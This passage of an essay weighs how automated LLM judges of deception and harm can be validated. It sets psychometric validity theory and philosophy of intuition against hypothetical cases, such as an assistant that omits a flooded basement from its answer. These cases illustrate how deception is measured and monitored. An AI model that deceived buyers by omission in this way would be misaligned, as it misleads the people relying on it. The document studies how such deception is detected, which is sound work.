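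Most of the published data that Campbell and Fiske examined met these requirements poorly. One study from the 1930s measured schoolchildren's traits with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of honesty correlated at only 0.12. The classmates may have been rating how much they liked each child. In another case, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 and with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so there was no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

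Passing these requirements still doesn't show that a judge measures deception. If both models learned from similar text to distrust salespeople, this could raise the correlation between their deception scores without affecting their rudeness scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a related problem with benchmarks. He analyzed language models' results from a public leaderboard using the statistical methods that psychologists use to find common abilities behind test scores. He found a dominant factor that seemed to stand in for the models' size. Two deception benchmarks could therefore rank models similarly because of something that comes with size and has little to do with deception.

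### Six kinds of evidence about a harm judge

Machine learning researchers have adapted these ideas. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) uses six kinds of validity evidence, drawn mainly from a framework by Jacobs and Wallach. The tests below are invented examples for a judge that scores a health chatbot's answers for harm.

| Kind of evidence | What the researcher asks | A test of the harm judge |
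|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Read 100 scored answers and see whether the judge flags harmless advice about sleep. |
| Content | Do the scores cover every part of the concept? | Check separately how well the judge detects dangerous doses, breaches of privacy and encouragement of self-harm. |
| Convergent | Do the scores match accepted measurements of the same concept? | Compare them with trained annotators' labels and correct the agreement for chance. |
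| Discriminant | Do the scores reflect a different concept? | Add swearing to safe advice and see whether the scores rise. |
| Predictive | Do the scores go with outside outcomes they should be related to? | See whether patients who received flagged answers about medicines made more dosing mistakes. |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores support predictions from theory? | See whether scores fall after training that should make the chatbot safer. |

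The tests depend on human judgment to different degrees. Face validity is little more than a researcher's impression, and convergent validity in this example is the usual comparison with raters. Counting dosing mistakes requires much less judgment about what "harmful" means, although someone has to decide that these mistakes are a relevant outcome.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using automated judges, would add a question from the psychologist Samuel Messick about the consequences of using the scores. For instance, if the company blocks every flagged answer, patients may lose accurate information about overdoses that they need in an emergency. This question is important for the company, but a bad consequence may not show that the judge measures the wrong thing, because the judge might score danger correctly while the company uses its scores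 badly.

### What researchers do in practice

Few researchers collect more than one kind of evidence. Desai and colleagues screened 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and 2025. In 27 of them, researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 tasks. The model labelled or coded data in 47 of the tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three.

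The researchers compared the model's output with another measure of the same concept in 39 tasks (38 in the paper's chart). They reported no validation for eight tasks. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind of evidence. Some of the comparisons were also weak. In eight tasks, researchers used labels from off-the-shelf software as the standard, and in six of those they did not check whether the software worked on their data. One comparison used 50 posts from a collection of 68,000.

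In 29 tasks, researchers didn't define the concept beyond a word or short phrase. One prompt just asked whether a post was offensive. Researchers gave the model a detailed definition, with rules about what to include and exclude, in only four tasks. This is a serious problem for construct validation, because a researcher who hasn't said what "offensive" means can't easily say what offensiveness should predict. Desai and colleagues want researchers to have a definition to validate the scores against, but they don't insist that it always go into the prompt, since detailed definitions sometimes make models perform worse.

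The survey excluded studies mainly about models' own behavior, including their ability to deceive, so its figures don't describe how deception judges are validated. But the deception studies in the previous section also relied mainly on agreement with human labels. Psychologists have not done much better with their own tests. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

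None of this counts against construct validation in principle, but it limits what its defenders can claim today. A team that has only compared its judge with raters can't appeal to a network of successful predictions, because nobody has tested those predictions.

### Where the predictions come from

Critics of the view can grant that construct validation works and still deny that it works without a foundation. Their argument has four steps.

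1. To validate a judge of deception by prediction, researchers must say what deception should and should not be related to.
2. They cannot learn this from the judge's scores, because the scores are evidence about deception only if the judge already measures it.
3. Other experiments on deception face the same problem, since the people who ran them also needed some way to recognise deception.
4. The expectations must therefore come, in the end, from what people already take deception to be.

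If this is right, the experiments rest on a prior understanding of deception, whether or not anyone asks a rater about it.

Defenders can hardly reject the opening step, because Cronbach and Meehl insist on it. They add that a construct can't be publicly validated unless the people who use it accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't.

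This could easily happen with deception. Suppose the bonus makes the assistant leave out the wet basement more often but never makes it say anything false, and the judge's scores rise. Someone who thinks people can deceive by omission will count this as a success for the judge, but someone who thinks deception requires a false statement will conclude that the judge is measuring something else. They agree about everything the assistant did, so running the experiment again with more buyers wouldn't settle their disagreement.

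The argument is more convincing about some expectations than about others. We expect warmth to be a poor guide to deception because we know that charming people can deceive. We expect less deception of the surveyor because we think deceiving someone involves giving them a false belief, and the surveyor already knows about the water. Both expectations come from our understanding of the concept of deception. But the expectation that a bonus will increase deception is an empirical guess about motives, based on experience with people, and it could be false of language models even if we understand the word correctly.

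### Expectations as revisable hypotheses

Defenders reply that it doesn't matter where an expectation came from. Scientists get hypotheses from many sources, including folklore and lucky guesses, and judge them by how well they survive testing. An ordinary idea of deception may supply the first hypotheses, but it isn't a foundation if experiments can overturn any part of it.

Cronbach and Meehl show how this could happen with an intelligence test. An investigator begins with seven tasks that seem to call for intellect. Scores on four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, correlate with one another, but the other three, including reaction time, have little to do with the rest. The investigator drops those three and decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block-design task with instructions given in mime proves closely related to the factor the four remaining tasks share,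 so the verbal interpretation looks wrong too. Both results give the investigator reason to revise the initial idea of intelligence.

Research on deception could proceed the same way. A team that starts by believing that only false statements deceive might find that misleading omissions produce the same false beliefs in buyers, become more common under the same incentives, and stop in response to the same instructions. The team would then have reason to put false statements and omissions in one category. If the two responded quite differently, the team might split the construct, which Cronbach and Meehl explicitly allow.

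This reply seems right about individual expectations, and a critic who claims that our ordinary idea of deception must be correct in every detail asks too much. But the reply doesn't fully answer the argument. In the intelligence example, the investigator reinterprets the concept partly because they had already accepted that the other tasks were relevant to intelligence. Without that assumption, the mime task would have shown only that several kinds of performance are correlated, and nobody would have had a reason to call what they share intelligence.

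Cronbach and Meehl also say that changing the network to fit new observations in effect redefines the construct. A team that gave up one expectation about deception after another could end up with a judge that made excellent predictions about something other than deception. Saying so requires some view of what deception is. Defenders can answer that researchers never revise everything at once, and that the expectations they keep while testing one of them are enough to ensure they are still studying deception. That is plausible, but the team is then always relying on a good deal that it isn't testing.

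The reply also does little to settle the disagreement between the two people about omission. The team's findings might persuade them that false statements and omissions have the same causes and effects, but one of them can accept this and still say that omission is closely related to deception without being a form of it.

### Validity as causation

The psychologist Denny Borsboom thinks the discussion of networks starts in the wrong place. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. This definition includes neither a network nor anyone's expectations.

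Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, separates validity from validation. Validation is the work researchers do to find out whether a test has the property of validity, which it either has or lacks regardless of what they believe. Borsboom also doubts that psychology has real nomological networks, and calls its loose theories "nomological sketchwork". The theory of deception in language models is much younger and surely looser still.

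On this account, correlation is not enough to make a judge valid. Suppose that in a sample of a chatbot's medical advice, the answers that recommend dangerous doses also happen to leave out the usual line about seeing a doctor. The scores of a judge that checks only for that line will correlate well with danger, and may even predict which patients come to harm. But the dose does not affect the scores, so the judge does not measure danger. A researcher can test this by changing only the dose and seeing whether the score changes.

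Borsboom's definition would be hard for a harm judge to meet, because the judge must measure an attribute that exists and affects its scores. That attribute can't be the injury itself. If a chatbot tells a father to give his daughter ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, any injury comes after he acts on the advice, but the judge may score the answer before he has read it, in which case the injury can't cause the score. The attribute must be something the answer already has, such as a tendency to injure people who follow it. This tendency probably exists, and pharmacologists can study it without asking anyone whether the answer is "harmful". It also depends on who follows the advice, since a dose that is safe for an adult may be dangerous for a child. A judge that doesn't know who is asking can't detect that difference.

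Harm in the wider sense is a harder case, because safety researchers may use the word for dangerous medical advice, leaked addresses and humiliating jokes, and it isn't obvious that these share an attribute that could cause a judge's scores. If they don't, a single harm score is not valid by Borsboom's definition, although separate scores for danger and loss of privacy might be. Humiliation may partly consist in how people react. The relevant reactions would then be those of the people the joke is about, which may differ from the opinions of a panel of raters.

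The definition is also lenient. A judge that responded to dangerous doses but also gave higher scores to any answer containing a swear word would still be valid for danger, because the dose would have some influence on its scores. Borsboom accepts this because he separates the question of whether a test measures an attribute from how well it does so. A company choosing a judge would need to know both, so Campbell and Fiske's comparisons would still be useful.

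Borsboom's account partly supports the view that experiments are enough, because it makes a judge's validity depend on what causes its scores, and experiments are good at finding causes. But to learn whether the attribute affects the scores, an experimenter has to vary the attribute itself. This is fairly easy with the painkiller, because the experimenter can use pharmacology to determine which dose is more dangerous. If the experimenter rewrites a joke to make it more humiliating, someone has to decide whether the new version is more humiliating, and they can't use the judge's response to decide.

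## The view that prior intuition has to come first

On the view that intuition has to come first, every study of deception or harm starts from an intuitive judgement, such as the experimenter's about which version of a joke is more humiliating, and further experiments can't replace that judgement. The argument for this view has four steps.

1. A study of deception has to select some cases and questions as being about deception and leave out others.
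2. Researchers make this selection with some grasp of the concept of deception.
3. The study did not supply that grasp, because it has no results until the researchers have made the selection.
4. Every study of deception therefore depends on an intuition that came before it.

The similar argument in the previous section was about what researchers expect deception to go along with, while this one is about the earlier choice of what to look at. Suppose a team wants to know how often property assistants deceive buyers. It collects the house transcript and several hundred others like it, but leaves out one in which the assistant misread the inspection date, because somebody decided that was a mistake and not a deception. If they had decided otherwise, the team would partly be measuring carelessness and could not have told this from its deception rate.

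Selecting cases with a written rule, such as KnownLieBench's, still depends on prior intuition, because somebody had to judge that the rule was about lying. A team could adopt a regulator's rule without asking whether it fits anyone's idea of deception, but it would then be studying breaches of that rule rather than deception.

The argument can support a weak conclusion, that we need intuition to pick the topic, or a strong one, that intuition also has authority over the results. If the strong conclusion is right, we should give up a finding when it conflicts with a firm intuition about a case. The weak conclusion does not imply the strong one. Suppose a museum asks a chemist to test its Roman coins and gives her everything its catalogue lists as Roman. She needs the catalogue to start, but she may still find that a third of the coins are modern forgeries.

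A defender of the strong conclusion will answer that a coin's composition doesn't depend on what the catalogue lists, while deception has no hidden makeup to discover. This may be true, but the argument above doesn't include that premise. The philosophers Frank Jackson and George Bealer have each tried to explain why intuition should have this kind of authority.

### Changing the subject

*A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), a course handout on Jackson's work, explains his slogan that serious metaphysics requires conceptual analysis. Metaphysics is about what the world is like, but Jackson thinks we must study our shared concepts in order to do it. Someone who asks whether people ever act freely is asking about free action as we ordinarily conceive of it. To find out what that conception is, Jackson considers possible cases and looks for the hypothesis that makes the best sense of how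 people would describe them.

Suppose a company announces that its assistant has never deceived a customer, but it counts only false statements made under oath as deception. The announcement is true by the company's definition, but customers still don't know whether the assistant deceives people, because the company has answered a different question. A research team that validated its judge against a definition nobody else would recognise would also have answered a different question.

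This gives ordinary judgements some authority, since they determine what would count as an answer to the customer's question. Finding the answer requires examining the assistant's conversations to see how often it deceives anyone. Jackson also allows us to adjust a concept that leads to unwelcome conclusions, although we then mean something slightly different by the word.

His argument is less helpful to a researcher who relies on her own intuition. If the authority belongs to shared judgements, her intuition is only a guess about what other people would say, which could be wrong. The obvious way to check is to run an experiment in which she describes cases to people and records their answers. So even if people's grasp of the concept has to come before a study of deception, the researcher needs to study people to learn what that grasp is.

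### Understanding a concept

Bealer instead trusts intuition because he thinks people who fully understand a concept can't be wrong about it in general. In *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, Bealer (1996) argues that philosophy can in principle answer most of its central questions without relying substantively on the sciences, and that in most conflicts with them over those questions, philosophy can have the greater authority.

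Bealer uses "intuition" to mean a conscious episode in which something seems true, and seems as if it had to be true. An intuition can outlast the corresponding belief. One principle of set theory still seems true to Bealer although he knows that it leads to contradictions, just as the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who have measured them.

A rater's label is often not an intuition in this sense. For example, annotators must apply KnownLieBench's rule on omissions even if a case seems deceptive to them. Gold labels are therefore fairly poor evidence of how cases seem to people, and a follower of Bealer needn't worry much if a judge's output differs from the labels.

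In *A Theory of the A Priori*, Bealer (1999) explains why intuitions should have any connection to the truth. He distinguishes two ways of having a concept. People have a concept nominally if they have beliefs or desires that involve it, even if they misunderstand it. For example, someone who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh has a belief about arthritis but misunderstands what it is. People have a concept determinately if they understand it without such mistakes or gaps.

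Bealer imagines a woman who uses the word "multigon" in her journal for pentagons, octagons and other figures with many sides. She has never considered triangles. Suppose the word expresses a definite concept that she fully understands, and she asks herself whether a triangle could be a multigon. Bealer thinks it will seem to her that it could if her concept is that of any closed figure with straight sides, and that it couldn't if her concept requires at least five sides. If her intuitions did not follow her concept, we would conclude that she had no definite concept or was not thinking clearly.

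He builds a definition out of this example. Let $p$ be a statement that identifies one property with another, such as "deceiving is intentionally causing a false belief". In one version of the definition, a person understands the concepts in $p$ determinately if she understands them in a way that guarantees the following:

$$p \text{ is true} \iff \text{she could settle by reflection, and stably, that } p \text{ is true}$$

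Her verdict is stable if she would still reach it no matter how much her intelligence and her stock of concepts improved. Bealer then weakens the condition because there are truths nobody could discover by reflection, such as that water is H₂O.

A rater who has only labelled false statements is in the same position as the woman with the journal when she first reads the house transcript. On Bealer's account, if she fully understands "deceive" and is thinking clearly, her intuitions can lead her to the right answer about the wet basement.

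It is hard to know whether a rater fully understands the concept of deception. Suppose three of five raters think that the assistant deceived the buyer and two think it didn't. Either group may have an incomplete grasp of deception. Some raters may have been tired, or they may be using one word for two concepts. The labels can't show which of these explanations is true, and testing whether a rater fully understands the concept would require knowing the right answer for the house transcript.

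Bealer allows that individual intuitions can be wrong. He connects truth with the theories that people would build from their intuitions in very good conditions, which they may approach only by working together over generations. He thinks we already come close to those conditions on elementary matters. These might include judging an assistant that calls a flooded basement dry, but probably not a case on which careful people differ. He also holds that no experiment could confirm or refute the connection between such theories and truth. Even if he is right, his argument gives authority mainly to an ideal inquirer's intuitions about deception, and much less to those of five annotators or the researcher who wrote their rubric.

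He has another argument against people who would exclude intuition altogether. A strict empiricist holds that only experience and observation are evidence, but no observation supports that principle, so by the empiricist's own standard nobody is justified in believing it. The same objection could be made against the claim that only experiments can validate a judge of deception, since that claim is not an experimental result. The objection is reasonable against the most extreme form of the view in the previous section. But it defends intuitions about what makes evidence good, and a researcher can rely on those without giving any authority to her intuition about the wet basement.

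### Galileo's telescope

The best-known objection to giving intuition authority is that nobody has checked it. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, accepts that philosophers adjust their theories to intuitions much as scientists adjust theirs to observations. But scientists can check their instruments. When Galileo saw mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. According to Cummins, the proper response was to point the telescope at an object of known size, shape and distance and see how the telescope distorted it.

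Cummins thinks that nobody can calibrate philosophical intuitions. Doing so would take a test key, a set of correct answers to compare them with. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* (2024), finds four conditions on such a key in Cummins's paper. A researcher who wants to calibrate people's intuitions about deception might use a panel's majority labels as the key.

| Condition on the test key | Do the panel's labels meet it? |
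|---|---|
| It gives access to what the intuitions are about. | Only if the raters can recognise deception, which is the point in question. |
| It does not come from the instrument being calibrated. | No. The panel's labels rest on the same kind of intuition. |
| It does not come from another source that needs calibrating. | No. Experts would be no better, unless they relied on the best theory of deception and not on their own intuitions. |
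| It does not rely on cases that everyone already agrees on. | Only if the panel includes disputed transcripts, where a majority label is least secure. |

The panel does better when the researcher is calibrating an automated judge rather than human intuition. The labels then come from people and the scores from a model, although the model learned from text that people wrote. The last condition also matters less. Cummins imposes it because testing someone who we know will agree is pointless, but we don't know in advance that a model will recognise an obvious lie. So the usual procedure can expose a bad judge even if Cummins is right. It still can't certify the raters, because their labels fail the third condition.

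Cummins thinks we could check intuitions against a fully worked-out theory, accepted for virtues such as simplicity and fertility. But such a theory would answer every question about its subject. He concludes that philosophical intuition is useless as a source of knowledge, because by the time we could calibrate it, we would no longer need it. He also suspects that our intuitions come from unspoken theories that are probably wrong.

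The conclusion that intuition would be useless seems too strong. A surveyor who could climb a tower and measure it with a tape may still prefer to use an instrument from the ground. Similarly, applying a complete theory of deception might take days for each transcript, including an interview with the buyer. A company with a million conversations would want quick judgements, if it had checked them against the theory on a few hundred. But Cummins's argument still limits the role of intuition, because once the theory existed, a quick judgement that conflicted with it would have no authority.

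### Would eyesight pass?

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* entry states the principle behind the challenge, which is that we may believe what a source tells us only if we have independent reason to think the source is reliable. But this principle leads to the same regress as checking raters against a further panel. Either the principle is false, or nobody is justified in believing anything, in which case intuition is no worse off than any other source.

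Irikefe makes the same point about eyesight. An optician tests your vision by asking you to read a chart, but she relies on her own vision to know what is on it. If someone tested her vision, that person relied on their own. By Cummins's third condition, nobody has ever calibrated human vision, yet we learn a great deal by looking.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson has pointed out that perception divides into sight, touch and the other senses, which we can use to check one another, but it is hard to see how to divide intuition like that. Irikefe replies that nobody has calibrated touch either, so under Cummins's rules, checking another sense against it would be like checking one untested thermometer against another.

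That reply shows that Cummins's third condition is too strict to apply to every source of evidence, but it doesn't show that intuition is as reliable as eyesight. Sight and touch could easily have conflicted, so their long agreement is some evidence for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that there are few other sources to check intuition against, because nobody uses their senses to find out whether an imaginary person knows something or acts rightly.

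Deception is only a partial exception, because interviewing buyers would test a rater's guess about what they believed about the basement, but not her intuition that failing to mention the water counts as deceiving them.

### Extrapolating from the easy cases

Galileo could calibrate his telescope on towers but not on a lunar crater of known size, and one of his opponents, Martin Horky, exploited this gap. Maynes (2012), in *Linguistic Intuition and Calibration*, adds that the atmosphere might have distorted only what astronomers saw in the sky, which tests on the ground would never have revealed. Understanding how a telescope works helps because it gives a reason to think that one that is accurate for towers will also be accurate for mountains on the moon.

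Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012) argue in *Intuition & Calibration* that Cummins overlooked a method they call extrapolative calibration. It combines a partial certified basis, a set of cases where we have reason to trust the answers, with a theory of the instrument that explains why its accuracy should carry over to other cases. The certified cases need to cover only part of the subject, so we can still learn something new from a calibrated instrument.

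Suppose raters catch 195 of 200 outright lies, in which the assistant contradicted the inspection report it had. Whether we should trust the same raters on the house transcript depends on how they caught the lies. If they compared each sentence with the report, they will find nothing wrong with the transcript, because every sentence about the house is true. If they worked out what the buyer would believe, their skill may carry over. Both methods produce the same score, so a researcher needs to study how the raters reach their answers.

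Weinberg and colleagues concluded that philosophers had no good way to do this yet, though they might in future. According to Irikefe, they thought ordinary, easy intuitions could serve as the certified cases, but nobody had a theory of how these intuitions work that would extend to philosophers' cases. For especially clear, reflective or expert intuitions, they thought there were theories that might extend, but no suitable set of certified cases to start from.

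Irikefe believes that the missing theory of ordinary intuitions already exists. According to this theory, people judge philosophers' examples with the same capacities they use every day. In Jennifer Nagel's version, recognising that someone in a story lacks knowledge is like seeing that a friend looks sad. Irikefe applies the theory only to cases that could easily happen in the world as it is, and the house transcript would easily qualify. He would also include a story about a winning lottery ticket, which is improbable but needs no change in the laws of nature, and leave out stories about people who split in two.

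He supports this with studies of how stable such judgements are. In one case, a man correctly believes that his wife is in hospital, but only because the hospital he telephones has another patient with her name. Edouard Machery and colleagues presented this case to people in 23 countries and 17 languages, and roughly 70% to 90% answered that the man did not know. Some apparent cultural differences also seem to come from the wording. When researchers removed an ambiguity from a Japanese question about what a name refers to, the share of participants giving the answer more common among Westerners rose from 30.6% to 50%.

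These findings are evidence of reliability, but they don't show that the answers are right, since people in all 23 countries could share a mistake. Irikefe's certified cases are also everyday judgements that we already trust, so his method extends that trust without providing an independent source for it. The house transcript raises a further problem, because people learned to recognise deception by dealing with other people, and it isn't clear that the same capacity works on a language model, whose intentions are uncertain.

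Irikefe also leaves it to experiments to ultimately settle whether a case produces reliable judgements. This is sensible, but then his defence of intuition doesn't support the strong conclusion. If an experiment shows that raters answer differently when the same transcript follows a different example, their intuition about that transcript can lose its authority.

In linguistics, intuitions need less support of this kind. Maynes discusses the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine at first although it is ungrammatical. People's mistaken acceptance of it is still evidence for linguists, because linguists study the mental abilities that produce the judgement. Raters' labels would likewise be evidence for a psychologist studying how people think about deception. A company checking whether its assistant deceives buyers can't defend its use of raters' labels this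 way, unless how people apply the word "deception" determines what deception is. Maynes points out that even a linguist has to know that the sentence is ungrammatical before calling its appeal an illusion.

### Judgements without consequences

Avner Baz, an ordinary language philosopher, rejects the idea that judging a described case is like judging a real one. As Irikefe presents his argument, if I tell you that someone knows something, you may rely on it and can rightly complain if I have misled you. Such consequences help keep what we say responsible and to the point. But a philosopher who gives an odd answer about an imaginary case risks nothing worse than what Baz calls "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus".

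Raters are in much the same position as the philosopher. If the buyer tells her brother that the assistant deceived her, he may refuse to use it, and the seller may demand that she withdraw the accusation. A rater who labels the transcript "deceptive" usually risks only a disagreement with other raters. So if Baz is right, a rater's competence with the word in ordinary life doesn't show that her labels are competent.

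Irikefe answers that consequences can make people's judgement worse. He cites a survey in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed almost 700 American adults a photograph of Barack Obama's inauguration, with the grounds full, and one of Donald Trump's, with the grounds half empty, and asked which showed more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the half-empty one, compared with 3% of non-voters. Irikefe attributes the difference to the Trump voters' political stake in the answer.

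The survey is a doubtful counterexample to Baz, because the participants lost nothing by answering wrongly. They were judging photographs for a researcher, much as raters judge transcripts. Someone who had to hire buses for the two crowds would probably have looked more carefully, although having a stake in the answer can also distort it.

His other evidence concerns moral dilemmas. Guy Kahane and colleagues asked people whether they should push a stranger to his death to save several others. They also asked how acceptable people found business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding an expense account by about $3,000. People who were more willing to sacrifice the stranger tended to be more lenient about the misconduct. The correlation was 0.25, or 0.31 when the researchers used ratings of how wrong the sacrifice was.

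Irikefe takes this to show that answers about imaginary cases are connected with everyday morality. However, the participants judged the executive on a questionnaire too, so the study mostly connects answers about some described cases with answers about others. The correlation of 0.31 is also weak, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation. Irikefe claims only that the two kinds of judgement can in principle be connected, and Baz could accept this while doubting that they usually are. A laboratory could look for better evidence by testing whether raters who call the house transcript deceptive are also less willing to rely on the assistant when their own money is at stake.

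### Which steps survive

None of these objections applies to the first three steps of the argument. Cummins and Baz doubt that we should trust answers about cases, but a researcher still needs some idea of what deception is to decide which transcripts to collect.

The fourth step is true if it means that each study depends on some earlier intuition, which may differ between studies. It doesn't follow that all studies depend on the same intuition, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't imply that one person is everyone's mother. One team might start from outright lies and another from complaints by buyers who felt misled, and each could give the other a reason to revise its initial assumptions.

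A defender of the strong conclusion would also have to claim that nobody can overturn the intuition that picked a topic without changing the topic. Jackson's argument makes this plausible for the clearest cases. If an assistant knowingly told a buyer that a flooded basement was dry, and a team decided that this wasn't deception, we would suspect that the team was no longer studying deception. The argument gives no authority to an intuition about the house transcript, because two people can disagree about whether the assistant in that transcript deceived the buyer while both are clearly still talking about deception.

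## The view that intuition is a starting point to be corrected

Even if researchers need intuition to choose their first cases of deception, they can later reject some of the intuitions they began with. Supporters of this view usually cite the thermometer. Early investigators of heat had little to rely on except how warm things felt, but their successors built instruments that we now trust more than touch. If those investigators had needed the independent test key that Cummins demands, they could not have started, because nobody had a list of correct temperatures either.

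### Measuring temperature without a thermometer

A mercury thermometer measures temperature only if mercury expands in a regular way as it gets hotter. To check this, an investigator would have to compare the mercury's volume with the temperature at many points, and that takes a thermometer. An alcohol thermometer only moves the problem, since someone must first check that alcohol expands regularly. In general, we want to know a quantity $X$ that we can't observe, so we infer it from something we can observe, $Y$, using a law:

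$$X = f(Y)$$

But we can't test a proposed $f$ without values of $X$ that we obtained some other way.

The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means involving a law), and Bas van Fraassen calls it the problem of coordination. Van Fraassen remarks that before anyone builds a thermometer, "there is no thermometer to settle that question" (quoted in Isaac 2019, *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*). Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is the standard history of how investigators overcame this problem. In outline, they took five steps.

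1. People judge by touch which things are warmer.
2. They notice that fluids take up more room in things that feel warmer. This justifies building a thermoscope, which shows which of two things is hotter but gives no numbers.
3. The thermoscope contradicts touch in particular cases. A cave feels cooler in summer than in winter, but the instrument shows that it is warmer. Investigators side with the instrument, which gives more regular answers across observers and occasions.
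4. They add a numbered scale, on the assumption that equal rises in the fluid mark equal rises in temperature. Nobody can verify this yet.
5. Victor Regnault, a nineteenth-century French physicist, compares thermometers of the same type with one another and rejects types that disagree among themselves.

Suppose two mercury thermometers both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but in a bath of hot oil one reads 250 and the other 254. At least one is wrong, and we can know this without knowing how hot the oil is. This is Regnault's test, which Chang calls comparability, and it needs no independent standard. But it can only rule thermometers out, since thermometers that agree may all be wrong by the same amount.

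Investigators could trust the thermoscope over touch about the cave only because the two agreed in most other cases. If fire had made the fluid shrink and snow had made it rise unpredictably, nobody would have had a reason to think the device responded to heat. Chang calls the attitude behind this the principle of respect. Investigators accept the system they inherit as a starting point, while suspecting that it is imperfect, and then use it to find its own faults. He compares this to seeing the scratches on his glasses while wearing them. He calls the process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and improves on it by some standard, such as consistency or scope.

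Chang's discussion of Daniel Fahrenheit includes an example of how repetition can remove a mistake. Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the temperature of the mixing vessel affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel would have to start at the temperature of the mixture, which is unknown. Chang's solution is to start the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measure the mixture, reset the vessel to that reading and repeat. Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 40 degrees, the vessel starts at 50, and warming the vessel by a degree takes a quarter as much heat as warming the fluids by a degree. The first three readings are then (4 × 40 + 50)/5 = 42, 40.4 and 40.08.

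The mistake shrinks because four fifths of each reading comes from the fluids, which are the same whatever the investigator guessed. If each reading had come entirely from the previous guess, he would still have had 50 however many times he repeated the experiment. A team that wants to correct its intuitions about deception likewise needs evidence that doesn't depend on those intuitions.

### Three rounds with a deception judge

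A team could begin with transcripts that its members have no doubt are deceptive or honest. In one, an assistant with the inspection report tells a buyer that a flooded basement is dry. In another, the assistant tells her about the water. The team then drafts a rule that an answer is deceptive if the assistant states something despite having good evidence that it is false. At this stage, the team's verdicts on the transcripts justify the rule, just as people's sense of warmth justified the thermoscope.

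In the second round, the team turns the rule into a rubric and applies it to several hundred transcripts. Some of the results contradict the raters' first impressions. They had called one brusque assistant deceptive because it sounded evasive, although it disclosed the water in its opening line. They had also passed a charming assistant that gave a false age for the roof. They accept both corrections. But the rubric also flags an assistant that was playing a pirate at the buyer's request and claimed to have buried treasure in the garden. The team keeps its intuition that this was not deceptive and amends the rubric to count a statement as deceptive only if the buyer is likely to believe it.

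The amended rubric refers to the buyer's beliefs, and in the third round someone points out that true statements can also produce false beliefs. The team rewrites the rule to cover any answer that the assistant could expect to leave the buyer with a false belief, then returns to the house transcript, which three of five raters had called "not deceptive". If interviews show that buyers come away thinking the basement is dry, the answer is deceptive under the new rule, and some of the three may change their minds.

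The corrections in the second round are much like the correction about the cave, because the raters could see that they had overlooked something. The third round is less like it, because a rater who still thinks that true sentences can't deceive will reject the new rule and keep his verdict. The team has no obvious reason to side with the rule. Investigators of heat sided with the thermoscope partly because its readings were more consistent, and the team could look for a similar reason to side with the rule.

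### Comparing a rubric with itself

The closest equivalent to Regnault's test would be to have several independent groups of raters, or an automated judge with several wordings of its prompt, apply the same rubric to the same transcripts, and then compare the verdicts. If the verdicts often differ, the rubric fails, even if nobody knows which verdicts were right.

Suppose three groups all agree on 96 of 100 transcripts under the rule about false statements, and on 74 under the rule about false beliefs. The rule about false statements does better on the test, but a rubric that told everyone to answer "not deceptive" every time would do better still. The principle of respect eliminates that rubric because it gets the flooded basement case wrong, but both serious rules get that case right. A team that let consistency decide would probably end up counting only lies, since it is easier to spot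 a false sentence than to work out what a buyer will believe. This is a reason to use the test to find rubrics that need more work rather than to choose between definitions.

A similar test already exists for model judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) examined how consistently judges score answers when the prompt varies. On HelpSteer-2, a collection of rated model answers, reliability ranged from 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity but only from 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. More detailed instructions tended to make scores more consistent across prompts, so low reliability doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is hopeless. Better instructions might fix it.

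The test would miss a shared fault. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that language models that check one another's evaluations can come to agree with each other while moving away from human judgment, for instance by amplifying a preference for fluent answers over accurate ones. Exposing such a fault takes a different kind of method, as Campbell and Fiske required. Interviewing buyers is one example.

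The analogy also assumes that correcting the rubric corrects the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by using a language model to reverse the meaning of the rubric while leaving the conversation and the answer unchanged. A judge that followed its rubric would have reversed its verdict too, but Google's Gemma did so in 16.8% of the pairs and Meta's LLaMA in 32.2%. Some of the reversed rubrics may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand, and stronger models may well do better. Still, a team using a judge like this could complete all three rounds and end up with much the same judge.

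### How people revise their criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* gives some idea of what happens when real people revise a standard while applying it. Shankar and colleagues used a Twitter post to recruit nine practitioners who had built applications with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a model's outputs, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and picks the automated checks that best match those marks. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the outputs from 100 tweets, with instructions to extract up to three well-known entities from each tweet, describe them and leave out hashtags.

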